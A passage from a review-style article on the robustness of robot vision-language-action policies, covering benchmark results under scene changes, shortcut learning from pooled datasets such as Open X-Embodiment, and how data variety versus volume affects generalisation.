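where s₀₀ is the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ are the rates with one change, and s₁₁ is the rate with both. This is the same comparison of retained shares as in the π0.5 example. They found consistently negative values, meaning that the policy did worse under two changes than its results on each would predict. Their test covers only one policy, and a consistent shortfall is much less dramatic than a collapse to 12.5 percent.

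Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested five policies on changes that accumulate over five levels. They first recorded 2,520 new demonstrations, covering 600 tasks in 100 simulated scenes, and fine-tuned the policies on them. At the first level, objects start in slightly different places, and the second moves them further. The third swaps objects around and adds irrelevant ones, the fourth changes their appearance or introduces unfamiliar objects, and the fifth rewords the instruction. π0.5, the best of the five policies, scored 65.2, 53.2, 36.0, 24.1 and 18.0 percent on the successive levels. The other four started between 29.0 and 43.3 percent and ended below 10 percent.

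These scores are not directly comparable with those on the original LIBERO. Even the first level was difficult, partly because the time limit was only 1.1 times the average human time. Allowing more time raised success rates, but the gains levelled off at about 1.3 times the human average. Almost every policy scored close to zero on tasks with three or more steps.

Rewording the instructions in LIBERO-X lowered the success rate by 3.3 points on average. Only 11.5 percent of attempts still succeeded before this change, so rewording removed more than a quarter of the remaining successes. That is a slightly larger share than the policies lost when objects were moved further in the second level. In LIBERO-Pro2.0, rewording made almost no difference to π0.5. One likely reason for the difference is that scenes in LIBERO-X have an average of six tasks each, compared with 2.6 in the original LIBERO,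 so the policy more often needs the instruction to select the right task.

π0.5 succeeded much less often with unfamiliar targets than with lookalike objects in the scene. At the fourth level, its success rate was 7.2 percent when the target was of an unseen kind, compared with 28.9 percent when the scene contained objects that resembled the target.

### Changes that the average hides

An average can stay stable even when many individual rollouts change. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GR00T N1.5, an earlier GR00T model, on four long household tasks, such as washing lettuce and stacking bowls in a cabinet. They ran each scene twice with the same starting state and random seed, once normally and once with a single change. The policy succeeded in 73.8 percent of the normal runs.

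Dimming the light to 80 percent of its normal level changed the outcome in 13 of the 80 pairs of rollouts. Seven successes became failures and six failures became successes, a net loss of one success in 80, so the average fell by only 1.25 points. At 40 percent of normal light, 18 pairs changed and the average fell by 2.5 points. Lighting could decide the outcome for any particular sink or cabinet, which a team that looked only at the average would miss.

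The other changes had clearer effects on average success. Slight, medium and heavy blur reduced it to 55.0, 22.5 and 0 percent. Three increasing levels of error in the position of the robot's base lowered it by 7.5, 15 and 26.3 points. The effect of turning the camera was less regular. Turns of up to 2 degrees made no net difference, while turns of up to 6 degrees lowered success by 18.8 points and turns of up to 10 degrees by only 13.8. With 20 scenes per task, differences of this size between neighbouring levels may be due to chance.

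Equal drops in performance can also come from different kinds of failure. Slight blur and the medium camera change both reduce performance by 18.8 points. Of the attempts that had previously succeeded but failed under slight blur, 36.4 percent ended before the robot completed the first stage of the task, compared with 19.0 percent under the camera change. Under heavy blur, all 59 such attempts failed in the first stage.

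These results apply only to tasks the policy could already do fairly well. The researchers screened 16 tasks and kept the four on which it succeeded in at least 12 of 20 normal attempts. They also tried π0, which succeeded in two of 40 normal attempts, and a small model called SmolVLA, which succeeded in one of 40. Both had too few successes to measure any further decline.

### Where the benchmarks disagree

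Lighting changes lowered performance by an average of 30 points in LIBERO-Plus but hardly at all in RoboCasa-Shift. RoboCasa-Shift only dimmed the light, while LIBERO-Plus also varied its colour, direction and shadows. LIBERO-Pro2.0 includes changes in colour and shadow too, but in its runtime test the normal lighting returns after a while. OpenVLA, the older model from which OpenVLA-OFT derives, fell from 76.5 to 4.4 percent under the LIBERO-Plus lighting but only from 64.6 to about 61 percent in the LIBERO-Pro2.0 test.

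Performance also depends on which cameras the policy uses. In LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA-OFT lost 11.3 points under changed lighting, while a version without a wrist camera lost 27.1. Fei and colleagues argue that the close view from the wrist changes less with the light. When they blacked out the fixed camera and left the wrist camera on, three policies still succeeded in 43 to 67 percent of attempts. With both cameras blacked out, success was close to zero.

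When camera conditions change, OpenVLA-OFT does better with its wrist camera in one benchmark and better without it in another. In LIBERO-Plus, it scored 59.7 percent with the wrist camera and 16.8 percent without it. In the fixed-offset test of LIBERO-Pro2.0, it scored about 15 percent with the wrist camera and 65 percent without it. Like the version without the wrist camera, π0 scored higher in LIBERO-Pro2.0, at about 59 percent compared with 15.8 percent in LIBERO-Plus. The difference between benchmarks may arise because LIBERO-Plus moves only the fixed camera, so the wrist camera remains reliable. LIBERO-Pro2.0 varies which cameras are affected from case to case and can also disturb the alignment between them. A claim that a policy is robust to camera changes therefore needs to specify which camera moved.

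The two benchmarks' scores under normal conditions do not always match either. OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.1 percent in both, but π0 scored 94.2 percent in LIBERO-Plus and 63.8 percent in LIBERO-Pro2.0. LIBERO-Pro2.0 uses fewer tasks, which may explain some of the gap. Differences in the version of π0 or its settings may also contribute.

### From simulation to real robots

Physical tests are much smaller. Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025), in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, compared four policies on a real two-armed robot. The tasks were wiping a dish, putting a sponge in a pot, unzipping a bag and folding a pair of shorts. They planned 50 trials per policy for each task and condition.

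π0 succeeded in 72.3 percent of trials under the training conditions, 66.8 percent with the objects in new positions and 58.5 percent with new objects in new positions. ACT, a smaller policy that the team trained from scratch for each task, fell from 48.3 to 17.8 and then 5.5 percent. π0 thus kept about four fifths of its success rate under the hardest condition, and ACT kept about a ninth. OpenVLA-OFT and another pretrained VLA, RDT-1B, began at only about 13 percent, so their losses of around seven points are not a sign of robustness.

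The size of the drop also depended on the task. With new objects in new positions, π0 fell from 87 to 81 percent on the dish task but from 67 to 37 percent on the bag task, where it had to grasp a small zipper. Small differences deserve little weight. Fifty trials can produce only even percentages, but some published rates are odd, such as 87 percent, so the exact counts are unclear.

π0 lost only 5.5 points on the real robot when objects were moved, but in LIBERO-Pro2.0, placing the target in a new position cut its success rate from 63.8 to about 3 percent. Coverage plausibly explains the difference, because the real-robot demonstrations varied the objects' positions, while LIBERO's keep them almost fixed. The robots, tasks and distances moved also differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of coverage. The real-robot test also cannot settle the disagreement about lighting, because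 it used constant overhead light and a plain white tabletop throughout.

*MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real results more directly. It tested published policies, without further training, on a benchmark that draws on more than 230,000 simulated indoor environments. The policies included three π models that had learned mainly from real robot data. On picking up objects and opening and closing furniture, the policies' success rates in simulation and on real robots had a correlation of 0.96. Small changes in the wording of an instruction or in the arm's starting position could cause large drops in performance, especially for older VLAs. A blocked camera could also cause large drops.

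The correlation supports using simulation to compare policies. It doesn't show that simulated and real success rates are equal, because it would be just as high if every policy succeeded half as often in simulation. It also doesn't show that a particular change, such as a new camera angle, lowers the success rate by the same number of points in both settings. *RoboCasa-Shift* doesn't answer that question for its own results.

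These simulations leave out some real-world differences. LIBERO-Pro2.0 varies the shape, size and colour of objects but not their mass, friction or stiffness, so it doesn't test whether a policy can handle a mug from another household that is heavier or more slippery than the ones in the demonstrations. It represents a dropped object by placing it somewhere the arm can reach, without simulating the fall.

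## Why do policies act on the wrong features?

A robot arm that reaches for the soup can's usual place after the can has moved is relying on a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) traced much of this shortcut learning to the way teams assemble robot datasets.

A policy observes task-relevant factors that determine the right action, such as the instruction and the position of the target object, along with task-irrelevant factors, such as the camera angle and the background. A policy has learned a shortcut if its choice of action depends on a task-irrelevant factor. This can happen whenever the two kinds of factor are correlated in the training data.

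Pooling separately collected datasets tends to create such correlations, even if each dataset is sound by itself. Suppose one laboratory films a robot from the left as it loads mugs, and another films a robot from the right as it wipes tables. In the pooled data, every view from the left shows the mug task, so a policy can choose the task from the camera angle and ignore the instruction.

Xing and colleagues saw something similar in three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of robot datasets. They tested the policies in a simulator that imitates scenes from two of those datasets. When told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one dataset, all three policies went to pick up a can of Coke, a task found only in the other.

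### Little variety and little overlap

Xing and colleagues examined 27 of the datasets in Open X-Embodiment, a selection that developers have used to train several policies. They used pretrained vision networks to convert the first image of each recording into a list of numbers, then calculated how similar the images within each dataset were. Every dataset was much less varied than standard image collections such as ImageNet. Even DROID, which was designed for variety, scored several orders of magnitude lower. The measure exaggerates gaps because similarity falls exponentially with the squared distance between images, so the ranking is more informative than the size of the gaps.

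Most of the 27 datasets contain fewer than ten tasks. Of the 182,158 tasks in total, only 165, or less than 0.1 percent, appear in more than one dataset. Only 13 of the 351 possible pairs of datasets, or 3.7 percent, share any task.

The images form separate clusters, one or more for each dataset. The instructions are closer together, because most laboratories record the same few skills, such as picking up objects and opening drawers. Xing and colleagues suspect that this imbalance makes policies rely more on the images than on the instructions, since networks tend to learn first from the inputs that differ most. They support the idea with a calculation for a linear model, which is far simpler than a VLA.

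Correlations can also arise within a single dataset. In one Berkeley dataset, people moving around the laboratory changed the background over time, and these changes coincided with changes in the task.

### Putting a number on the correlation

Xing and colleagues measure the correlation with normalised mutual information, which is 0 if two factors are independent and 1 if each completely determines the other. For a task-relevant factor u and a task-irrelevant factor v, it is

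2 × I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)),

where the entropy H is the uncertainty about a factor in bits, and the mutual information I is how much of that uncertainty disappears once the other factor is known. They then consider two equally weighted datasets that have no tasks or camera angles in common. Within each dataset, task and angle are independent. The formula simplifies to

4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum of four entropies, those of the task and the angle in each dataset.

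The formula simplifies because the camera angle shows which dataset a recording comes from and nothing more about the task. That is one bit of information, so I = 1. In the pooled data, each factor's entropy is the average of its entropies in the two datasets, plus one bit for the choice of dataset. H(u) + H(v) is therefore C/2 + 2, which gives 4/(C + 4).

When each dataset has one task and one angle, as in the mugs and tables example, neither varies within a dataset, so C is 0. The result is 1, which means the angle reveals the task completely. If each dataset instead has four equally likely tasks and four equally likely angles, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, so C is 8 and the result is 4/12, or 1/3.

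The shared information is one bit in both cases, but the value is lower in the second because the angle leaves more of the task undetermined. There, the angle narrows eight possible tasks to four, and the policy needs another cue, such as the instruction, to choose among them. The policy could still use the angle to rule out the other four tasks, which would be a mistake in a new kitchen.

Removing the remaining correlation between task and camera angle requires datasets that overlap. Xing and colleagues give an upper bound on the correlation that shrinks as the datasets share more tasks and angles, and reaches zero when they share all of them. This bound does not hold in general, because the correlation also depends on how often each task and angle appears in each dataset. Suppose two datasets of equal size both contain mugs and tables, each filmed from the left and the right, with task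 and angle independent within each dataset. In the first, 90 percent of recordings show mugs and 90 percent are from the left. In the second, 10 percent show mugs and 10 percent are from the left. The bound gives zero, but 41 percent of the pooled recordings show mugs from the left, compared with the 25 percent expected if task and angle were independent in the pooled data.

A policy on a real robot can act on an irrelevant feature even when that feature only partly correlates with the correct movement. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull a book off a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. Both movements were equally common in the demonstrations, but each occurred more often with a different background colour. In tests with a white background, the policy succeeded in 44 percent of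 attempts, because it often pulled horizontally and made the upper book fall. Rebalancing the demonstrations raised its success rate to 84 percent.

### When more camera angles make things worse

Xing and colleagues tested their account with pairs of datasets in LIBERO. The task was always to put a bowl on a plate, but the bowl's starting position and the instruction varied. Each dataset in a pair had its own set of starting positions and its own range of camera angles. They then swapped the combinations and checked whether the robot moved toward the bowl or toward the place associated with the camera angle.

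The experiment tested two VLAs, π0 and the smaller MiniVLA, and a policy without language input. When each dataset had little variety and the gap between the datasets was large, all three policies relied entirely on the shortcut and never succeeded on the swapped combinations. Widening each range of angles, or bringing the two ranges closer together, reduced their reliance on the shortcut and eventually led to some successes. More bowl positions per dataset helped the two VLAs but not the policy without language, which had no instruction to use instead.

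In one experiment, MiniVLA's success on new combinations fell to zero when researchers increased the number of camera angles from two to ten by giving each of the ten tasks its own angle. This happened because the change made task and angle more strongly correlated. Their normalised mutual information is about 0.46 if five tasks share one angle and the other five share another, but it is 1 if every task has a separate angle.

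A policy can also learn a shortcut from a factor that stays fixed in the training data, even when another factor varies. In a real-robot test in *The Moving Eye*, Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a GR00T model to put pens in a holder, using recordings from many camera positions but with the holder always in the same place. The model succeeded in 95 percent of attempts, but in only 71.9 percent when the holder was moved by its own width.

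### Linking the datasets

Xing and colleagues also fine-tuned π0 on a real arm. In 20 demonstrations filmed from the left, the robot put a bag of tissues on a plate, and in 20 filmed from the right, it put a bag of snacks on the plate. Both bags were on the table every time. When the researchers swapped the cameras, the policy succeeded in 20% of trials and often picked up the wrong bag.

They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both sides. Success on the swapped pairings rose to 0.75, and no attempt showed the shortcut. The training data still contained no tissues filmed from the right and no snacks filmed from the left. If half of the recordings from each side showed the third object, the normalised mutual information between object and camera angle would still have been 0.4, so the policy stopped using the camera angle while it was still clearly correlated with the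 object.

The test was small, with 10 trials per condition. The two swapped pairings together probably had 20 trials, so the rates correspond to 4 and 15 successes. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, but the second policy also had more data, and the experiment did not include a policy trained on the same amount of extra data without the link.

Tang and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale. They recorded a robot picking up five kinds of object, including watches and nail clippers, with a camera that never moved. A policy trained only on these recordings succeeded in 43 percent of attempts when the camera moved during the test. When half the training data came instead from the pen task, filmed from many fixed and moving positions, success with the five objects rose to 83 percent. Varied camera angles in one task therefore helped the policy handle objects it had seen from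 only one angle.

### Editing the images

If collecting linking data is too expensive, software can alter existing recordings instead. Xing and colleagues used an image model to generate a right-hand view for each image filmed from the left, and vice versa. This raised π0's success rate on the swapped pairings from 0.2 to 0.55, compared with 0.75 for the third object. With so few trials, the difference between the two remedies may be due to chance.

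The researchers also swapped objects between scenes. The software cut the target out of each image, filled in the background, pasted in a different object and put the original elsewhere as a distraction. Human reviewers scored each attempt from 0 (no shortcut) to 1 (clear shortcut). The average score fell from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real robot and from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation. The researchers did not report success rates for this method.

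Altered images can also do harm. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* that too large a share of synthetic video can make π0's predictions less stable. At the scale of Open X-Embodiment, the evidence concerns the robot's appearance. *OXE-AugE* (2025) varied it in 16 of the collection's datasets, expanding them to 4.4 million recordings, and improved success with unseen combinations of robot and gripper by up to 45 percent. It left camera angles and backgrounds for future work.

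### Grasping an object and finding the right one

A policy doesn't need the instruction if the scene already shows which task to do. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu et al., 2026) trained a VLA without any instructions. On 24 simulated household tasks, it succeeded in 44.6 percent of attempts, compared with 47.8 percent for the version trained with instructions. In the part of LIBERO where several tasks share the same scene, it succeeded in only 9.8 percent, while the version trained with instructions succeeded in 97.4 percent.

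Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, measured grasping separately from finding the named object. In their simulation, an apple, an orange, a mug, a marker and a Rubik's cube lie on a tabletop, and the instruction names one to grasp. Besides success, they recorded whether the robot grasped any object and whether its hand ended within 5 centimetres of the named one. The table shows SmolVLA's results, with 100 attempts per row.

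| Where the objects could be | Grasped the named object (%) | Grasped any object (%) | Ended near the named object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own region, 4 × 6 cm | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Own region, 8 × 12 cm | 37 | 48 | 93 |
| Own region, 12 × 16 cm | 41 | 50 | 100 |
| Anywhere on the table | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Three small regions per object, as in training | 44 | 57 | 100 |
| The two small regions not used for that object in training | 0 | 31 | 2 |

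The last two rows are the clearest evidence of a shortcut. The policy had seen every object and every region in training, but not these combinations. It grasped something in 31 percent of attempts, but never the named object, and its hand almost never ended up near that object.

The other rows are weaker evidence that grasping stays reliable while object selection fails. With the larger regions, the hand nearly always ended near the right object but grasped it less than half the time, which is a failure of grasping. With objects anywhere on the table, grasping succeeded in only 15 percent of attempts even when there was a single object and so no choice to make. Increasing the data for five objects from 10,000 to 100,000 demonstrations did not help SmolVLA and improved π0.5 only from 4 to 6 percent. Emukpere and colleagues trained only π0.5's action expert, so full training might have produced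 a better result.

Some features mislead policies more than others. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Up Strategically*, trained six models on simulated data in which, for example, every star was blue and every cup was red. They then asked the models for a blue cup when only a blue star and a red cup were present. All six models followed the colour more often than the type of object. π0.5 followed the colour in about 79 percent of the attempts that followed either colour or object type. Size had the least influence in five of the six models.

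### How much the model matters

Xing and colleagues' theory assumes that task and camera angle are independent within each dataset, although their Berkeley example violates this. Their controlled experiments deliberately correlate the two, usually with two small datasets, and their π0 tests do so during fine-tuning. These experiments show that a correlated dataset can cause shortcuts, but not which shortcuts a policy learns from all of Open X-Embodiment, or how many of the policy's failures those shortcuts explain. The study also did not examine whether some model designs are less prone to shortcuts than others.

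In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) repeated the camera-angle experiment with two LIBERO tasks and found large differences between models trained on the same data. On the swapped combinations, π0 attempted the wrong task 99 percent of the time, while the much smaller SmolVLA never did. SmolVLA completed only 10 percent of its attempts, however, so avoiding the shortcut did not make it reliable. Giving SmolVLA π0's vision-language model made it much more prone to the shortcut.

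Gerigk and colleagues also changed the training method to make the task harder to infer from the images. This eliminated π0's shortcut and raised its success on the swapped combinations from 0 to 48 percent without new demonstrations. With π0.5, the method failed in one of three training runs. They tuned the method's strength using results on swapped combinations, which may have inflated these figures. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) raised success in a similar test from 0 to 58 percent, but they combined a new training objective with altered images.

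Another possible cause is that robot training damages the model's language ability. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a vision-language model only on robot data reduced its score on POPE, a test of yes-or-no questions about objects in images, from 88.87 to 0.04 percent. Guessing would score far higher, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers, in which case the score doesn't show how much of its ability remained.

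In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the damage to the action expert, which usually starts untrained. Each recording contains many images but only one instruction, so the action expert learns to rely on the images. Its early errors also disrupt the language model attached to it. They first trained the action expert on images and movements alone, then added instructions. In simulated pick-and-place tests, this raised the success rate from 56 to 84 percent with unseen objects and from 66 to 92 percent with unseen containers.

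Lost language ability cannot explain every case, however. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the target object in LIBERO scenes and measured where in the image the object's name directed the model's attention. π0's attention did not follow the object to its new position, an ability the model had already lost during pretraining on robot data. π0.5's attention did follow the object, but the arm usually still went to the old position.

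The instruction can influence π0.5's movements directly or through the image, by marking where the named object is. When Zhang, Li and colleagues blocked the route through the image, the number of attempts that reached the moved object fell from 29 to 0 out of 200. When they instead blocked the direct route, the number rose from 29 to 64. The model was therefore using the object's real position, but a learned link between the instruction and the object's old position usually overrode it. Strengthening the image route and suppressing the direct route raised task success from 16.6 to 40.8 percent without retraining.

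## Does variety in the data matter more than volume?

A team with time for 1,600 demonstrations could record them all in one kitchen or record 50 in each of 32 kitchens. The second dataset would be the same size but have much better coverage. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured how much that difference matters. They recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 rollouts on real robots. Later studies have built on their design.

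### Rooms, objects and repetitions

Most of the experiments used two tasks. In one, the robot picks up a capped drink bottle, tilts it over a mug as if to pour, and stands it on a red coaster. In the other, it places a computer mouse facing forward on a mouse pad. People recorded the demonstrations with hand-held UMI grippers, and about 90 percent of the recordings were usable.

The team made three collections for each task: 32 objects in one environment, one object in 32 environments, and 32 environments, each with its own object. Each collection had about 120 demonstrations per object or environment. They then trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of the objects or environments, using all of the demonstrations, half, a quarter, and so on. This let them see the effects of variety and volume separately.

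Every test used objects or environments that were not in the training data. A person scored each step of the task out of 3, and the researchers divided the total by the maximum, so a perfect rollout scored 1. They mixed the rollouts of different policies in random order to keep the scoring fair.

Policies for both tasks scored above 0.8 on unfamiliar objects in the same room after training with eight objects, and above 0.9 after training with 32. Unfamiliar rooms were harder, and the first few extra training rooms raised scores less than the first few extra objects had. Adding rooms improved scores even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same, which is the most direct evidence that variety itself was responsible.

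More demonstrations in the same rooms helped only up to a point. With 8, 16 and 32 pairs of room and object, scores levelled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations respectively, or about 50 per pair. In the largest test, with 16 rooms and four objects in each, the researchers varied the total from 64 demonstrations to 6,400. Scores barely improved beyond about 800.

Recording several objects in each room helped when there were few rooms, but with 16 rooms, one object per room worked about as well as four. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend visiting as many places as possible, using a different object in each, and recording about 50 demonstrations per place. This ties every object to one room, and such correlations can create shortcuts, but the policy can't infer the task from the room here because the task is the same everywhere.

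The recipe was also tested on two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data for both in one afternoon. The table shows the results for all four tasks in eight unfamiliar environments, with 40 attempts per task.

| Task | Average score | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pouring | 0.922 | 85.0 |
| Placing a mouse | 0.933 | 92.5 |
| Folding a towel | 0.950 | 87.5 |
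| Unplugging a charger | 0.887 | 90.0 |

Lin and colleagues advise collectors to vary the 50 demonstrations at each place by changing the gripper's starting height and angle every time and spreading the objects over the whole reachable area, because a policy otherwise works only from certain starting positions. But they advise collectors to perform the task itself in the same way and at a similar pace.

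### A forecast from six points

Lin and colleagues found that the results roughly follow a power law,

Y = bX^a,

where Y is the shortfall from a perfect score (1 minus the score), X is the number of training objects, environments or pairs, and b and a are constants fitted to the results. The exponent a is negative, so the shortfall shrinks as X grows. Plotted on logarithmic axes, the relationship is a straight line. The number of demonstrations fits such a line much less well, because its effect soon levels off.

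The researchers predicted from the fitted line that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would need 1,191 pairs of environment and object. At 50 demonstrations each, that is 59,550 demonstrations, compared with 1,600 from the 32 pairs they had.

The forecast implies a rough value for the exponent. The policy trained on 32 pairs scored 0.933, a shortfall of 0.067. If the fitted line passes close to that result,

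a ≈ ln(0.010 / 0.067) / ln(1,191 / 32) ≈ −0.53.

With this exponent, doubling the number of pairs cuts the remaining shortfall by about 30 percent, and halving it takes almost four times as many pairs. At that afternoon's pace, four people could record the 59,550 demonstrations in about 19 afternoons. Finding 1,191 different places and mice would probably be harder than making the recordings.

Lin and colleagues did not test this forecast, and it is fragile because it extends a line fitted to six points (1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pairs) to 37 times the largest number tested. If the line still passed through the result for 32 pairs, an exponent of −0.45 would change the forecast to about 2,200 pairs, and an exponent of −0.60 would change it to about 760.

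Their formula also assumes that enough variety can eventually remove the whole shortfall. They considered adding a constant for errors that no amount of data would fix, but six data points were too few to estimate it. If a slippery gripper always lowered the score by 0.02, no number of rooms would bring the score to 0.99. The score also gives partial credit, so a score of 0.99 does not mean a 99 percent success rate. The pouring policy, for example, scored 0.922 but had a success rate of 85 percent.

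Each policy in the study learned a single task and received no instruction. The researchers used one learning method and four tasks, all tested in the same eight environments. They expect more dexterous tasks to require more than 50 demonstrations per place.

### Where the gains level off

While Lin and colleagues varied objects within one category, such as different bottles, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Choose What to Manipulate*, varied the number of kinds of object from one to 16. Their robot threw away a named piece of rubbish or fetched a named drink from a shelf. A separate detection program drew a box around the object in the camera image, so the policy did not have to find it. The team trained 76 policies and gave each one 480 attempts with 16 unfamiliar objects in an unfamiliar environment. For every number of kinds below 16, they repeated the experiment with five random selections,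 so a lucky choice of objects is less of a concern.

The broad pattern was the same. Scores rose with the number of kinds, but by less each time. With 16 kinds in the rubbish task, half the demonstrations worked nearly as well as all of them. An exponential curve fitted the shortfall better than a power law, explaining 99.4 and 99.9 percent of the variation in the two tasks, while the power law explained 94.4 and 99.2 percent.

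Wu and colleagues present this as a contrast with the earlier study because they misread its power law as implying improvement without limit. Lin and colleagues' law describes a shortfall that shrinks towards zero, so the score it predicts never exceeds 1, and its gains diminish too.

The candidate curves for the shortfall from a perfect score differ mainly in what they predict beyond 16 kinds of object. An exponential that falls to zero would reach a near-perfect score sooner than a power law. A curve that levels off above zero would never reach a near-perfect score, but it also fitted well, explaining 98.4 and 99.5 percent of the variation. Five data points are too few to show which curve is right. The score also rewards speed, so slow but successful attempts could account for part of any remaining shortfall.

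The choice of objects mattered as well as their number. Wu and colleagues trained 20 policies on different sets of eight kinds of object, and the scores varied considerably. In the rubbish task, where the items have very different shapes, policies trained on a good mix of shapes did markedly better. In the drinks task, where the shapes are similar, the mix made much less difference. A count of objects is therefore only a rough measure of variety, since a fourth tall bottle probably adds less to a dataset than the first crushed can.

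### Does this hold for VLAs?

Neither study measured how a VLA improves with more varied data. Like a VLA, though, Lin and colleagues' policy used an image network pretrained on a large collection of ordinary images. When they trained the same network from scratch on pouring demonstrations from 32 pairs, the score fell from 0.90 to 0.03. Thirty-two rooms were enough only because pretraining had already exposed the network to a far wider range of scenes.

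VLAs have had even more pretraining of this kind, which might reduce the number of rooms they need, but they also have to work out from an instruction which object to handle. Wu and colleagues trained another version of their policy on the same data but gave it the target's name as text instead of a box. It scored between 40 and 63 percent across their tests, even though it was tested only on objects from its training data. The version with boxes scored between 88 and 95 percent. A curve measured with boxes may therefore be too optimistic for a policy that relies on instructions.

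Black and colleagues ran the closest test of this question with a VLA. They trained versions of π0.5 on recordings from different numbers of homes, up to about a hundred, and tested them on household tasks in environments absent from the training data. Each version saw the same number of training examples, so the comparison separates the effect of variety from that of volume. Performance generally rose with the number of homes. The version trained on the most homes did about as well as a comparison model that had also trained on data from the test environments.

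This result supports Lin and colleagues' main finding in a much more general model. Data from about a hundred homes was enough to make up for having none from the test environment. The model matched one trained on data from that environment, but this doesn't show that it was reliable there, since the other model may also have been unreliable. The result also relied on the large share of training data that came from other sources.

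Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, combined results from 327 papers and found that the performance of robot models improves with more data, larger models and more computing power, again roughly as a power law. This is evidence that scaling works in robotics, but larger datasets usually also cover more scenes and tasks, so a comparison across papers cannot show whether size or variety produced the improvement.

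### Deciding what to vary

Lin and colleagues let everything in a room vary at once because no list of the differences between real workplaces is complete, but this gives the team little control over which differences the data covers. If a robot fails mainly when its camera has moved, 30 new rooms filmed from the usual angle will not help much.

*Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (2025) describes a more targeted method for improving a policy that performs poorly in the setting where a team wants to use it. The team can collect only a fixed number of additional demonstrations. It divides its existing data into a standard set, with normal lighting, the usual table and no clutter, and a separate set for each factor it has varied. For each factor, it uses a curve to predict how more data of that kind would change performance in the target setting. It then collects new demonstrations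 for the factors with the largest predicted gains.

Suppose the curves predict that 50 more demonstrations with new camera angles would raise the success rate from 60 to 72 percent, while 50 with new lighting would raise it to 61. The team should begin with the camera angles. As these demonstrations accumulate, the camera curve flattens, and at some point 50 demonstrations that vary another factor would raise the success rate more.

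The method can also fit curves to combinations of factors, which matters because Fei and colleagues found that two changes together can do more harm than their separate effects suggest. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Five factors with ten settings each give 50 separate settings but 100,000 combinations. A team can also fit curves only for factors it has thought of, while a new room brings in differences that nobody had listed.

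### Training on the changes themselves

Adding variety in some factors can help much more than in others. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* fine-tuned π0.5 on five kinds of change, with one version of each applied before the task and another during it. For each of these ten cases, it collected ten demonstrations on each of eight simulated tasks, or 800 in total. It mixed these with 800 ordinary LIBERO demonstrations to preserve the model's existing skills, then tested the model under the same kinds of change on eight other tasks.

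| Change | Success before fine-tuning (%) | Success after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the arm's path | 19.8 | 96.3 |
| Robot's joint positions | 78.7 | 91.7 |
| Camera calibration | 8.1 | 20.8 |
| Position of the target object | 61.9 | 68.8 |
| Position of the place to put it | 71.0 | 73.2 |
| Average | 47.9 | 70.1 |

More than two thirds of the average gain came from the obstacle. Performance under the other four changes improved by less than 9 points on average. This may be because the unfamiliar view had disrupted π0.5 more than the obstacle itself, as the test with frozen images suggested, and a few demonstrations could make that view familiar. After a camera shift, however, the same position in the image corresponds to a different position on the table, and the size and direction of the error vary from shift to shift.

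Only the altered versions of the eight test tasks were new to the model, because the 800 ordinary demonstrations came from all 40 LIBERO tasks. The experiment therefore shows that practice with an obstacle in one task can help with an obstacle in another, but not that practice with these five kinds of change helps with a sixth.

A much larger experiment suggests that variety may not matter more than volume. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful trajectories that they had generated in altered scenes. The model's success rate on their own benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, rose from 67.9 to 79.5 percent. Most of the improvement came from tests with camera changes, where the success rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent. When the robot started in new positions, the rate rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent.

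On *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the improvement disappeared. When the change came before the task, the model trained on the extra data succeeded in 59.2 percent of attempts, and the model trained without it in 59.3 percent. When the change came during the task, the figures were 63.8 and 64.3 percent. The extra data did not help even in the category that includes fixed changes to the camera, where the figures were 45.0 and 49.7 percent.

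The most likely explanation is that the two benchmarks alter scenes in different ways. Fei and colleagues built their training data by expanding LIBERO with the same kind of automated changes they use for testing. Those changes do not alter the wrist camera, and they include none of the timing changes in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*. Both models failed every attempt under those timing changes. The 20,000 trajectories therefore covered one set of changes well but did not make the model robust in general.

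The gain of 22.2 points from 1,600 demonstrations is not comparable to the gain of 11.6 points from 20,000. The experiments used different models, and each group measured its gain on the kinds of change it had chosen for training.

### The case for built-in structure

If varied data mainly helps a policy handle the kinds of changes found in that data, a policy that learns everything from examples may need examples of an enormous number of conditions. Li and Brock (2026) argue in *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* that no realistic amount of data will be enough for some tasks. They study tasks in which objects press, slide or turn against each other, such as unlocking a door with a key.

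They give two reasons. First, contact makes outcomes extremely sensitive to small differences. A key that is slightly off-centre may jam instead of sliding in, so experience with one lock may be a poor guide to the next. Second, skilled people rarely jam a key, so more demonstrations mostly add to the same narrow range of situations.

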